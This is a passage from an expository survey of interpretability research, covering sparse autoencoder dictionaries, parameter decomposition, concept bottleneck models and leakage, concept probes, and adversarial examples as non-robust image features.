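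One possible reason is that text is already sparse before it enters a network, and a random network may preserve much of that structure. A dictionary trained on a random network can then have entries that respond to particular words and score well. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different words activated each entry. In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect of more abstract features, but this didn't happen in the random ones. So training does affect which features a dictionary finds, but the usual scores don't reflect this.

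In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, they let each direction turn at most 37 degrees from its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted dictionaries scored almost as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable a language model judged the entries to be, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a few entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. If a dictionary can get these scores while staying close to random directions, the scores are poor evidence that it has found the model's own directions.

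The same researchers also tested four kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions. Each autoencoder likewise had 3,200 entries, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as features of real text seem to, all four autoencoders explained 71 per cent of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all among the most frequent, while the best, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none.

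### Features with more than one dimension

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many features are curved shapes, whereas every dictionary so far has been built on the assumption that a feature is a single direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a loop, and those for temperatures, ages and colours also form smooth shapes. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions changed gradually too, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

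An autoencoder can represent a loop with a small, fixed group of entries that together span the space containing it, or with many entries that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found a messy mixture of the two. The penalty helps to explain this. Suppose a point on a circle of radius 1 lies halfway between two perpendicular entries. Rebuilding it from those two takes a total strength of 1.41, while an extra entry that points straight at it needs only 1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows more generally that the usual penalty favours extra directions for features like this.

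Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling may explain the disagreement between seeds, since two training runs could cover the same shape with different but equally good tiles. This probably accounts for some of the disagreement, but to explain most of it, the shapes would need more dimensions than a flat circle or the tiles would have to be very irregular. If a flat circle has four evenly spaced tiles and a second set is rotated as far from the first as possible, the matching tiles are 45 degrees apart. Their directions have a similarity of 0.71, which just reaches Paulo and Belrose's threshold, and with more tiles the matches would be closer. The unmatched entries in Paulo and Belrose's study also tended to be unrelated to their partners, whereas two tiles on the same loop should both be about days of the week.

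*Block-sparse featurizers* try to fix this problem directly by grouping the dictionary's entries into blocks of a few dimensions and limiting the number of active blocks. All the dimensions in an active block can be used, because the limit applies only to the number of blocks. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains that the method assumes each concept occupies a small subspace and only a few concepts are present at once. This is still an assumption about the network's parts, though broader than the one it replaces.

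### Choosing a dictionary by description length

We can compare such different dictionaries by how many bits we need to describe the activations with each. Sparsity alone is misleading at the extreme, because a dictionary with an entry for every text in its training data would need only one active entry per text, but we would learn nothing from it. Description length includes the bits needed to specify which entry is active, about 30 in a dictionary with a billion entries, and a full count would add the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers use description length to choose the size of a sparse autoencoder.

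*Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which introduced the block-sparse method, uses the same principle to choose the block size. For example, if a dictionary has 1,000 three-dimensional blocks and ten blocks are active, naming the active ones takes log₂ C(1000, 10), or about 78 bits, where C(1000, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 things from 1,000. If we treated the same dimensions as 3,000 separate entries with 30 active, naming the active ones would take about 239 bits. Either way, we would also have to send 30 strengths.

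This comparison is a little unfair, because an ordinary dictionary might cover the same concept with one active entry instead of three. So the researchers measured description lengths for DINOv3, a vision model. At a fixed error, the blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size they tried, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest.

TechTalks' *Why Goodfire’s block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough in AI interpretability*, an article about the company behind the method, cautions that language is more discrete than the visual world and may suit single directions better. Bhalla and colleagues found loops and curves in Llama, which is some evidence against a sharp contrast between language and vision. Description length could settle the question for each model separately, but only after we fix the permitted error and the code. A different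 code could change the answer, as in the two-neuron network.

### Testing which features are real

Another approach tries to separate the good entries in an existing dictionary from the bad. With tens of thousands of entries, some will seem to track any given property by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with a method from statistics. The method creates a fake copy of each entry, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other entries but no link of its own to the property. A classifier then tries to predict the property from the real and fake entries together. An entry passes if the classifier relies on it much more than on its copy, and the results for the fakes show how many entries would pass by chance.

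Enkhbayar applied this to 512 of the most active entries in a dictionary for Pythia 70M, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. 129 entries passed with the expected share of false discoveries set at 10 per cent. Enkhbayar's conclusion that most of the remaining three quarters are noise or spurious correlations goes too far, because an entry for legal language could be a good feature and tell us nothing about whether someone liked a film. The guarantee on false discoveries also depends on how well a bell curve approximates the entries' strengths, which is doubtful because the strengths are often exactly zero. The test concerns what the entries can predict, so it doesn't show that the model uses them.

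*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao et al., 2026) proposes two scores that don't depend on human labels. *Fidelity* measures how well a set of units rebuilds the activations, and *stability* measures how well we can tell the units apart when several are active. Strict stability requires the overlap between any two units to stay below 1/(2K − 1), where K is the largest number of units active at once. The limit is 0.2 for three active units and about 0.01 for fifty. Real dictionaries seldom meet this condition, so the researchers set aside the most extreme overlaps and counts of active units. The stability score is the largest share they can keep while still meeting the condition.

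They found that neurons had high fidelity but low stability, and that existing public dictionaries were usually more stable but rebuilt the activations less well. Their own design, in which an entry must pass a learned threshold to become active, had the best average of the two scores in all eight combinations of model and data they tried, with stability above 98 out of 100 each time. They also compared its entries with the small units of meaning in HowNet, an expert-compiled dictionary of concepts. A few entries matched a single unit, but more often a unit corresponded to several entries from different layers, so the entries seem to be finer than the human concepts.

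If a dictionary meets the "stability" condition, each activation vector has only one sparse description *in that dictionary*. The name is misleading, because two quite different dictionaries could both meet the condition, so it doesn't measure whether training with another seed would give the same result. The score also depends on how we measure overlap. Neurons are perpendicular in the ordinary sense, so their overlap would be zero. They get a low score only because Hu and colleagues measure angles in a way that takes the model's actual activations into account, which may well be the better choice.

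### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the best defence so far of the idea that there is one true dictionary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that this dictionary exists, so that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list. They then prove that if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active entries, and any smaller dictionary would need at least 2K for some inputs.

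Their everyday example is a person whose window looks out on a tree beside a pavement. If this person invented one word for the pair, they would need a second word meaning "without the pavement" to describe a tree by itself. They would have been better off using "tree" and "pavement" from the start.

The coloured shapes don't contradict the theorem, even though the nine combinations need only one active entry where the true features need two, because that example isn't varied enough. The theorem requires every set of K features to occur together in many different proportions, but no plain square is both blue and red, and when "blue" and "square" occurred together, they always had equal strength. If blueness and squareness varied independently, a single "blue square" direction couldn't reproduce all the results. How far the theorem applies to language therefore depends on whether language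 is more like the tree and the pavement or more like the coloured shapes. Some topics combine freely, but many properties exclude each other or always occur together, and the main theorem doesn't cover those.

A second result applies to dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. Under further conditions, including a suitable number of active entries, these dictionaries should find the most common true features first, and larger ones should keep those and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions by training dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for purposes such as search. About 70 per cent of the entries in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their entries, compared with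 at most 15 per cent for an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

They also looked at hierarchies, such as places within larger places. A separate theorem covers these and predicts that if a general feature disappears when it splits into specific ones, it should return alongside them in a large enough dictionary. In the three hierarchies they checked, the largest or second-largest dictionary recovered each level best, and some general features did disappear and return. They shouldn't return if feature splitting simply replaces coarse entries with finer ones.

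These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a dictionary's entries are arbitrary. They don't yet show that the entries are parts of the model's computation, since a common pattern in the texts could also turn up at every size, and patterns in text can survive even in untrained networks. We also don't know whether these results from embedding models hold for the models that Leask and colleagues or Paulo and Belrose studied.

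### Dividing the weights instead

If the trouble with dictionaries is that they describe activations, we could instead divide the weights, which are what the network learned. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this, called *parameter decomposition*, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The method looks for a set of components, each a full set of weights that are mostly close to zero. The components must add up to the original weights, which the researchers call faithfulness (a narrower sense than the one used so far). As few of them as possible should be necessary for any one input (minimality). Each should also be simple, meaning that it involves few directions in each layer.

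The example of five properties in two dimensions shows how the criteria work together. The weights that place the properties in the plane form a table with two rows and five columns, one column for each property. We could split the table by rows into two components, one for each neuron, or by columns into five. Either way, the components add up to the original and are equally simple. But we would need both row components for nearly every input, and only one column component for an input with one property, so the column split is better by the criterion of minimality.

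Braun and colleagues tested the method on this case, among others, and it found the five columns almost exactly. It also did well on a network that computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and on one that spread each function over two layers, where a dictionary for a single layer would have split each function in half. But the method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. A successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), is more robust and works on somewhat larger networks.

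These are better tests than most dictionaries have been given, because the researchers knew the right answer. But they knew it because they had designed tasks with separate parts, and a language model's task has no list of parts to check against. Minimality and simplicity are also still preferences about what makes a good division. If we required only that the components add up to the original weights, we could divide any network in infinitely many ways.

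### What the disagreement between dictionaries shows

Disagreement between dictionaries doesn't show that a language model has no natural components. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, and most of the autoencoders still missed over 90 per cent of them. Someone who saw only that two of these dictionaries disagreed might have wrongly concluded that there were no true directions to find.

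There is direct evidence that the autoencoder causes some of the disagreement between training runs. Its penalty rewards combining features and leaving gaps in them, whatever the network does, and changing the autoencoder's design can considerably raise the overlap between seeds. Natural divisions at several levels of detail would explain another part of the disagreement. Slater's account of kinds already allows for such levels, since "animal" and "tiger" can both be good categories. A small dictionary has room for only some fine distinctions, so one training run might make them among legal citations while another makes them among punctuation marks. If coarse and fine features can exist side by side, as Peng and colleagues found, a realist can accept both and say that the full list of natural components has levels. A pluralist will reply that we still have to choose a level for each purpose,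 but this is a much smaller disagreement than the one about whether there are any natural components to list.

Stitching could help separate these explanations if researchers applied it to two dictionaries of the same size trained with different seeds. An unmatched entry from one dictionary improves the other if the second lacked some information, and makes it worse if the second already had the same information, divided differently. Researchers would then have to intervene on both versions, because only the network's later layers can show which division it uses, or whether it uses both.

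Some of a model's behaviour may not be produced by any particular feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was true and useful, but no line of the program's code contained such a rule. The habit came from many other rules working together. A language model's caution or tendency to flatter could arise in the same way. A dictionary might still contain an entry that is active whenever the model flatters someone, because flattering text has a recognisable style, but a researcher who took that entry for the source of the habit would be mistaken.

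## Image classifiers explained by concepts that people choose

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders look for components first and name them afterwards. Many who study image classifiers instead start with concepts that people already use. Some of them train a new network that can classify an image only through the concepts on their list, rather than searching a finished network for components that match.

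### Building the concepts in

The first part of a *concept bottleneck model* predicts a value for each concept on the list from an image. The second part makes the final decision using only those predictions. Others had built such systems before, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave them their name and showed that they could be about as accurate as ordinary networks.

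One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In *independent* training, the second part learns from the correct concept labels. In *sequential* training, it learns from the first part's predictions, including the mistakes. In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimising

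error on the task + λ × error on the concepts

where a larger λ keeps the predictions closer to the labels. The standard network in the last row ignores the concepts:

| Training | Knee X-rays (root mean square error in grade) | Birds (share misidentified) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

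The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees, but it reduced accuracy on birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. But it also lets a user correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact in the X-ray, she can change that value, and the second part will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the correct ones. Replacing two of the ten reduced the error on knees from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

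They tested this only with a simulated user, who never made a mistake. They point out that the results for birds are optimistic because they had given every bird of a species the same attributes, so the simulated user never came across an unusual bird.

Human concepts can also make a network rely less on irrelevant cues such as the background. In another experiment, the researchers pasted birds of each species onto that species' own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the joint bottleneck model misidentified 48.2 per cent. Many species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the bottleneck model less likely to associate a colour with a background.

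The case for human concepts is strongest for tasks like grading the severity of knee arthritis, because radiologists already use those concepts to do it. If a network used other terms, someone would have to translate them before a doctor could check the result.

In a network with a bottleneck, all the information passes through the units that carry the human labels, so these units are real components of the network. But a unit can represent something other than its label, so the bottleneck doesn't settle the dispute about natural terms.

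### What a unit carries besides its label

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a bottleneck model to tell odd digits from even ones in images of handwriting. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct answer for both concepts was therefore always "no", which would allow no more than 50 per cent accuracy, but the model reached 69 per cent.

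It could do this because the first part predicts probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the "is a 4" unit might give 0.03 for a 9 and 0.001 for a 0. Both values mean "not a 4", but the second part can use the difference to tell the digits apart. Across the data, the unit's activation had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. The researchers had trained the first part before the second, so the odd-or-even task did not influence the first part's training.

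Researchers call this *leakage*. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. A concept's unit leaks information about the task, as with the digits, if it carries more information about the right answer than the correct concept label does. Leakage between concepts occurs when one concept's unit carries extra information about another concept.

Leakage gets worse if the list of concepts leaves out something important. Mahinpei and colleagues made up a task with three independent numbers, where the answer is "yes" if at least two are positive. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case, with ties counting as half. If we know only the signs of the first two numbers, we know the answer when the signs agree and have to guess when they differ. The signs differ in half of the "yes" cases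 and half of the "no" cases, so a quarter of all yes-no pairs are ties, and the best possible AUC is 1 − ¼ × ½, or 0.875. A joint bottleneck model with units labeled as only those two signs scored 0.999, so the units must also have carried information about the third number.

One remedy is to round each prediction to "yes" or "no" before the second part receives it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* holds that this stops leakage by definition, as long as the concepts are trained separately from the task. But rounding doesn't guarantee that the concepts matter. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the images, much as enough arbitrary questions can identify a person.

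### A defence of leakage

Most researchers in this field want to get rid of leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some of it is necessary, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals doesn't include scales, a model that uses only the list will do badly on reptiles.

What matters, on this view, is where the extra information goes. Write X for the image, Y for the right answer, C for the listed concepts and R for whatever else the bottleneck carries. Leakage is *benign* if it meets two conditions. The first is that R supplies what the list lacks:

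I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here I(Y; R | C) is the information that R gives about the answer to someone who already knows the concepts. The second condition is that the model's information about each listed concept stays in the part of the bottleneck that a user's correction replaces. Otherwise, the model could keep using the old value after the correction.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested bird classifiers that used only 22 concepts. One model had 500 extra unlabelled units, and its training penalised errors that remained after someone had corrected all the concepts. It identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for a model designed not to leak information beyond the concepts. The first model predicted the concepts almost as well as the second, and it still improved when the researcher corrected them. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five units with the largest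 weights for each species.

This is a good reply to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. It is weaker evidence that the leaky model is just as easy to understand. Five large weights can have less effect than 500 small ones combined, and the model's extra 26 points of accuracy must come largely from information that the 22 concepts don't cover. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't give a fuller one from the same list. That is true, but a user of the leaky model needs to know how much of a decision the listed concepts account for.

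### Looking for a concept in an ordinary network

Most networks have no concept bottleneck, but people still have questions about them in human terms. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a network that recognises doctors in photographs. We may want to know whether its prediction depends on the person being a woman. Because that question is about a human category, we would still have to answer it even if we had a perfect account of the network in terms of its natural components.

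*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a popular way to explain image classifiers using concepts that people choose. To look for "striped", a researcher collects photos of striped things and random photos, runs the network on both, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at some layer. The *concept activation vector* is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. So far, this is an ordinary linear probe, like the ones later researchers trained to detect harmful requests.

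The researcher then tests whether the direction affects a decision. Suppose the layer has two activations and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). For one photo, the network's score for "zebra" rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. A small step in the "striped" direction then raises the score at a rate of 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The researcher repeats this for many photos of zebras and reports how often the rate is positive. This method is called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors".

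The result is reliable only if the direction represents the intended concept. If most of the striped photos show animals on grass, the vector may partly represent grass, and the score for "zebra" could rise for that reason. Koh and colleagues also found that linear probes on a standard network recovered the concepts less accurately than a bottleneck did, with an average error of 9 per cent for bird attributes compared with 3 per cent. They add that even an accurate probe doesn't show how to change one concept in the activations without disturbing others, which makes it hard to test whether the network uses that concept.

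### Readable, used and possibly wrong

A probe's success can reveal very little about the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Similarly, a photo's pixels already contain all its information about stripes, so a powerful enough probe could find stripes in the pixels before the network processed them.

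Jacqueline Harding's three conditions require more, namely information, use and possible misrepresentation. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* applies them to a pattern of activations across all the inputs of some task and works out how to test them. In Othello-GPT, "mine" did well on these conditions.

A probe that works on new inputs shows that the activations carry the information. To test whether the system also uses it, a researcher changes an activation vector so that probes can no longer read the property from it, leaves the vector otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the system does worse. A probe that gave "striped" a probability of 90 per cent should now give it about 50 per cent. Since we don't know how the later layers read the property, Harding requires the change to work on every successful probe that could plausibly read it the way they do.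 She suggests counting only linear probes that are no larger than necessary, but treats this as an assumption that evidence could overturn.

Leaving the vector "otherwise unchanged" is harder. In one of Harding's examples, a language model fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". The model might use information about both which nouns are singular and how the sentence is structured. If erasing the information about nouns also damages the information about structure, a drop in performance doesn't show which one the model was using.

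The "is a 4" unit shows why the condition of use is about information, not just components. The second part of that model depended on the unit, so removing it would have lowered the model's accuracy. But there were no 4s, so the unit can't have helped by distinguishing them from other digits.

The condition that a representation can be wrong helps explain a model's failures. Suppose a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Its activations may represent "waltzes" as a verb, an explanation that makes sense only if activations can be wrong. A researcher can test this by changing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, then checking whether the model accepts the sentence.

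Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation condition. It argues that representing or misrepresenting something doesn't by itself explain a success or failure. It also objects to tying representation to a single task, because we would like to say that a model represents a property in general.

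### The airplane in the hangar

Even a component that meets all three conditions doesn't come with a name. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses a network, studied by Bau and colleagues, that had learned to classify scenes, including airfields and hangars. One of its neurons responded to the parts of photos that showed airplanes. Nobody had trained the network to recognise airplanes, so it seemed to have learned the concept because the concept helped it recognise the scenes.

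Bau and colleagues labelled each neuron automatically by comparing the image regions that activated it with regions that another program had labelled from a fixed list of concepts. Räz points out that the best match on a list may be wrong if the right concept isn't on it. Letting people look at the regions doesn't fully solve the problem, because they could describe the same region in many ways. Where we see an airplane, the network may be responding to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". Räz compares this to W. V. Quine's argument that we can't tell exactly what speakers' words refer to from what they point at.

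Harding's conditions alone don't determine whether the neuron represents airplanes or shiny tubes. If every airplane in the data is a shiny tube and every shiny tube is an airplane, a probe for one will work for the other, and erasing one will erase both. But we have to choose a label before we can explain some of the network's errors. Suppose the neuron also responds to a polished railway carriage, and the network mistakes a train shed for a hangar. If the neuron represents airplanes, it misrepresented the carriage. If it represents shiny tubes, it represented the carriage correctly, and the network's mistake was to treat shiny tubes as a sign of hangars.

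The choice of label isn't arbitrary, though. If the neuron doesn't respond to a wooden biplane, "airplane" is a poor label for it, whoever chooses it. Räz recommends combining several methods and using artificial images, which would let researchers separate properties that usually occur together. TCAV also helps, because researchers can choose as many examples of a concept as they like. They must still choose among the labels that fit every image they have tried, and that choice matters when someone uses the label to predict what the network will do with a new kind of image.

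### Taking the concepts from the trained network

Since 2023, researchers have tried to avoid guessing the list of concepts in advance by having language models suggest them or by taking them from a network that has already learned the task. MIT announced a method of the second kind in March 2026, in *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the technical details in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*.

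The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an ordinary image classifier. For each dictionary entry that matters to the classifier's accuracy, GPT-4.1, which can read images, receives ten images that activate the entry and ten that don't, and proposes a name. GPT-4.1 then labels whether each concept is present in up to 1,000 images. The researchers train a bottleneck on these labels, followed by a simple linear classifier that makes the decision.

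De Santis and colleagues train new units for the bottleneck on GPT-4.1's labels, which makes the units fit their names. They decided against using the autoencoder's entries directly because an entry's name is only a guess about what the entry does.

To limit leakage, they keep the number of concepts behind each decision small. They multiply each concept's activation by its weight, ignore the signs, and count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95 per cent of the total. If the contributions to a class are 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three make up 90 per cent and the first four 96 per cent, so the count is four. MIT describes the method as using only five concepts for each prediction, but five is the average of this count, so some decisions need more. Here are the accuracies at that level, along with the best of the earlier methods they tried, which in each case used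 concepts suggested by a language model:

| Images | Original network | New method | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of objects) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The earlier methods suffered partly from poor lists. For skin lesions, the suggestions included "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show.

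The researchers also checked for leakage by replacing the concepts with random words. One earlier method matched the original network on birds even with random words and only one or two concepts per decision. It had labelled each concept only on images of the species it was meant for, so detecting the concept amounted to detecting the species. The comparison in the table uses a version without this flaw. With the new method, real concepts beat random words when decisions used three to five concepts, but the difference mostly disappeared with ten or more. Random words also did far better than chance however many concepts were used, so leakage remains a problem even with short explanations.

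Another recent idea is to keep the human list of concepts and use the network to find what is missing from it. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes places by their distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But a traveller who goes underground can get closer to both, which makes no sense until we add the concept of depth.

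Parisini and colleagues look for this pattern by comparing the directions for human concepts with those of a sparse autoencoder. Two human concepts are *frustrated* if the sign of their similarity differs from the sign of the product of their similarities to some third direction. For example, the two distances are negatively related to each other, but both are negatively related to depth, so the product is positive. In simulations, frustration was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, but only when the researchers weighted directions by their effect on the network's decision. With ordinary angles, they found no significant difference. The method can indicate that a concept is missing, but a person still has to identify it.

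### The costs of the compromise

The explanation describes a new bottleneck model rather than the original network. The new model uses GPT-4.1's version of each concept, and its accuracy on skin lesions is 6.6 percentage points lower than the original's. The two must therefore disagree on at least 6.6% of those images, so an explanation of the new model's decision can't be the whole explanation of the original's. The sparse autoencoder also influences where the activations are divided, and any pattern that predicts well but has no human name is likely to get a misleading one.

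Some methods also drop concepts on purpose. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a language model scores the named concepts, and the researchers remove those that are hard to see, don't help to tell the classes apart, or are shortcuts such as the background of a photo. This makes sense for building a better classifier, but the filtered list can't explain mistakes caused by a shortcut that was removed. In the experiment with shuffled backgrounds, the standard network failed largely because it relied on the background.

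People who prefer human concepts lose something too, because experts no longer choose the terms. GPT-4.1 named and labelled all 2,648 concepts in the list for ImageNet. Some concept names for images of moles refer to skin tone, perhaps because GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighting around the mole. De Santis and colleagues say that nobody has a systematic way to check whether a bottleneck has learned a concept as intended or through an accidental correlation. A doctor can still overrule a concept, and in one case removing "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" corrected a wrong diagnosis of skin cancer. But she can do this reliably only if her understanding of the concept matches what the model has learned, which is easier to achieve with ten concepts that radiologists chose themselves.

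## Image features that predict well but that people cannot see

A classifier that works from a list of human concepts cannot use a pattern that predicts well but that nobody can see or name. Ordinary image classifiers seem to use many such patterns. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In a famous case, a network correctly classified a photo of a panda. After researchers added a faint pattern that looked like random noise, the network classified the photo as a gibbon with even more confidence, though people could see no difference. To make such a pattern, an attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the score of the wrong class, then changes every pixel slightly in that direction. The philosopher Buckner points out in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory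 of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that other networks with different training data often give the altered image the same wrong label, which is hard to explain if each network has its own random flaws.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these alterations change patterns that help to predict the class of ordinary photos. To test this, they altered each training image slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to another class, and relabelled the image with that class. A photo that plainly showed a dog might now have the label "cat". They then trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels.

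They chose the other class in two ways. In one version they picked it at random for each image. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that, for example, all dogs became "cats". Here are the accuracies on ordinary photos from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of things, and Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photos in a few broad classes:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
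|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, a classifier that had learned what dogs look like to people would label every ordinary dog a cat, so it would do worse than guessing. The new classifier must have learned from patterns that people couldn't see in the altered images, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photos, where they correlate with the correct class.

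The fixed rule also deals with an objection by the researcher Gabriel Goh, who showed that the alterations can carry a little visible information too. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) imagine a visible feature with the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can shift by only 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them, but the alteration shifts it 0.1 towards each label, and a classifier could learn from that. If every cat is labelled "dog", the same alteration only lowers the feature from 1 to 0.9. The feature still points towards "cat", so it can't explain the classifier's success on ordinary photos.

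Another critic, Eric Wallace, objected that the new classifier was merely copying the old one, which had learned from correct labels. Engstrom and colleagues mostly agree but argue that this supports their view. The new classifier could copy only the patterns in the alterations, and copying them would not have helped it classify ordinary photos unless they also predicted the class in those photos.

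### Small changes that are large for the network

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is *useful* when the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. The patterns in their experiment are useful but non-robust.

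They also analyse a simple case in which each class follows a bell curve, and an example with made-up numbers shows the main idea. Suppose cats and dogs differ in two independent measurements. On a visible one, their averages are 10 apart, and individual animals vary with a standard deviation of 5. On a faint one, the averages are only 0.2 apart, but the standard deviation is 0.1. Either way the gap is two standard deviations, so the two measurements predict the class equally well. Now suppose an attacker can change any image by up to 0.2:

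| Classifier uses | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Visible measurement only | 84% | 83% |
| Both measurements | 92% | 50% |

A change of 0.2 barely affects the visible measurement, but on the faint one it equals the whole difference between an average cat and an average dog. The attacker's change looks small to us but is large by the classifier's measure. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. Standard training rewards whatever predicts the class, whether that is ears, a tail or an equally predictive pattern that we can't see.

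They argue that no explanation of a classifier that relies on non-robust features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. If they are right, a method that forces explanations into a readable form will hide some of what the classifier uses. To get explanations that are both meaningful and faithful, researchers would have to build human preferences into training. This can reduce accuracy. In the example, giving up the faint measurement lowers accuracy by eight percentage points.

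### Quirks of a single network

Some adversarial examples do exploit flaws in one network. Preetum Nakkiran altered images in ways that fooled the target network but not others, and a classifier trained on the altered images did not learn to recognise ordinary ones. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the original experiment with similar results and then measured how common each type is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design but different random seeds. If an alteration also changes the outputs of those four, it has probably changed a pattern in the data, and if it hardly changes them, they call it an *adversarial bug*. They score each alteration from about 0, for a pure bug,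 to about 1, when the four networks' outputs for the original and altered images differ as much as their outputs for two ordinary images, one from each class.

On networks with standard training, a sizable share of successful weak attacks were bugs. When attackers could make larger changes, most successful attacks used predictive features. The two types also differ in how fragile they are. The researchers randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured the altered images, as they had done with images during training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95 per cent of the time. Those designed not to fool other networks kept it 4 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent went back to the correct label. Crawford and colleagues think the two types probably lie on a continuum, and warn that the measure won't work for networks that differ greatly from one training run to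 the next.

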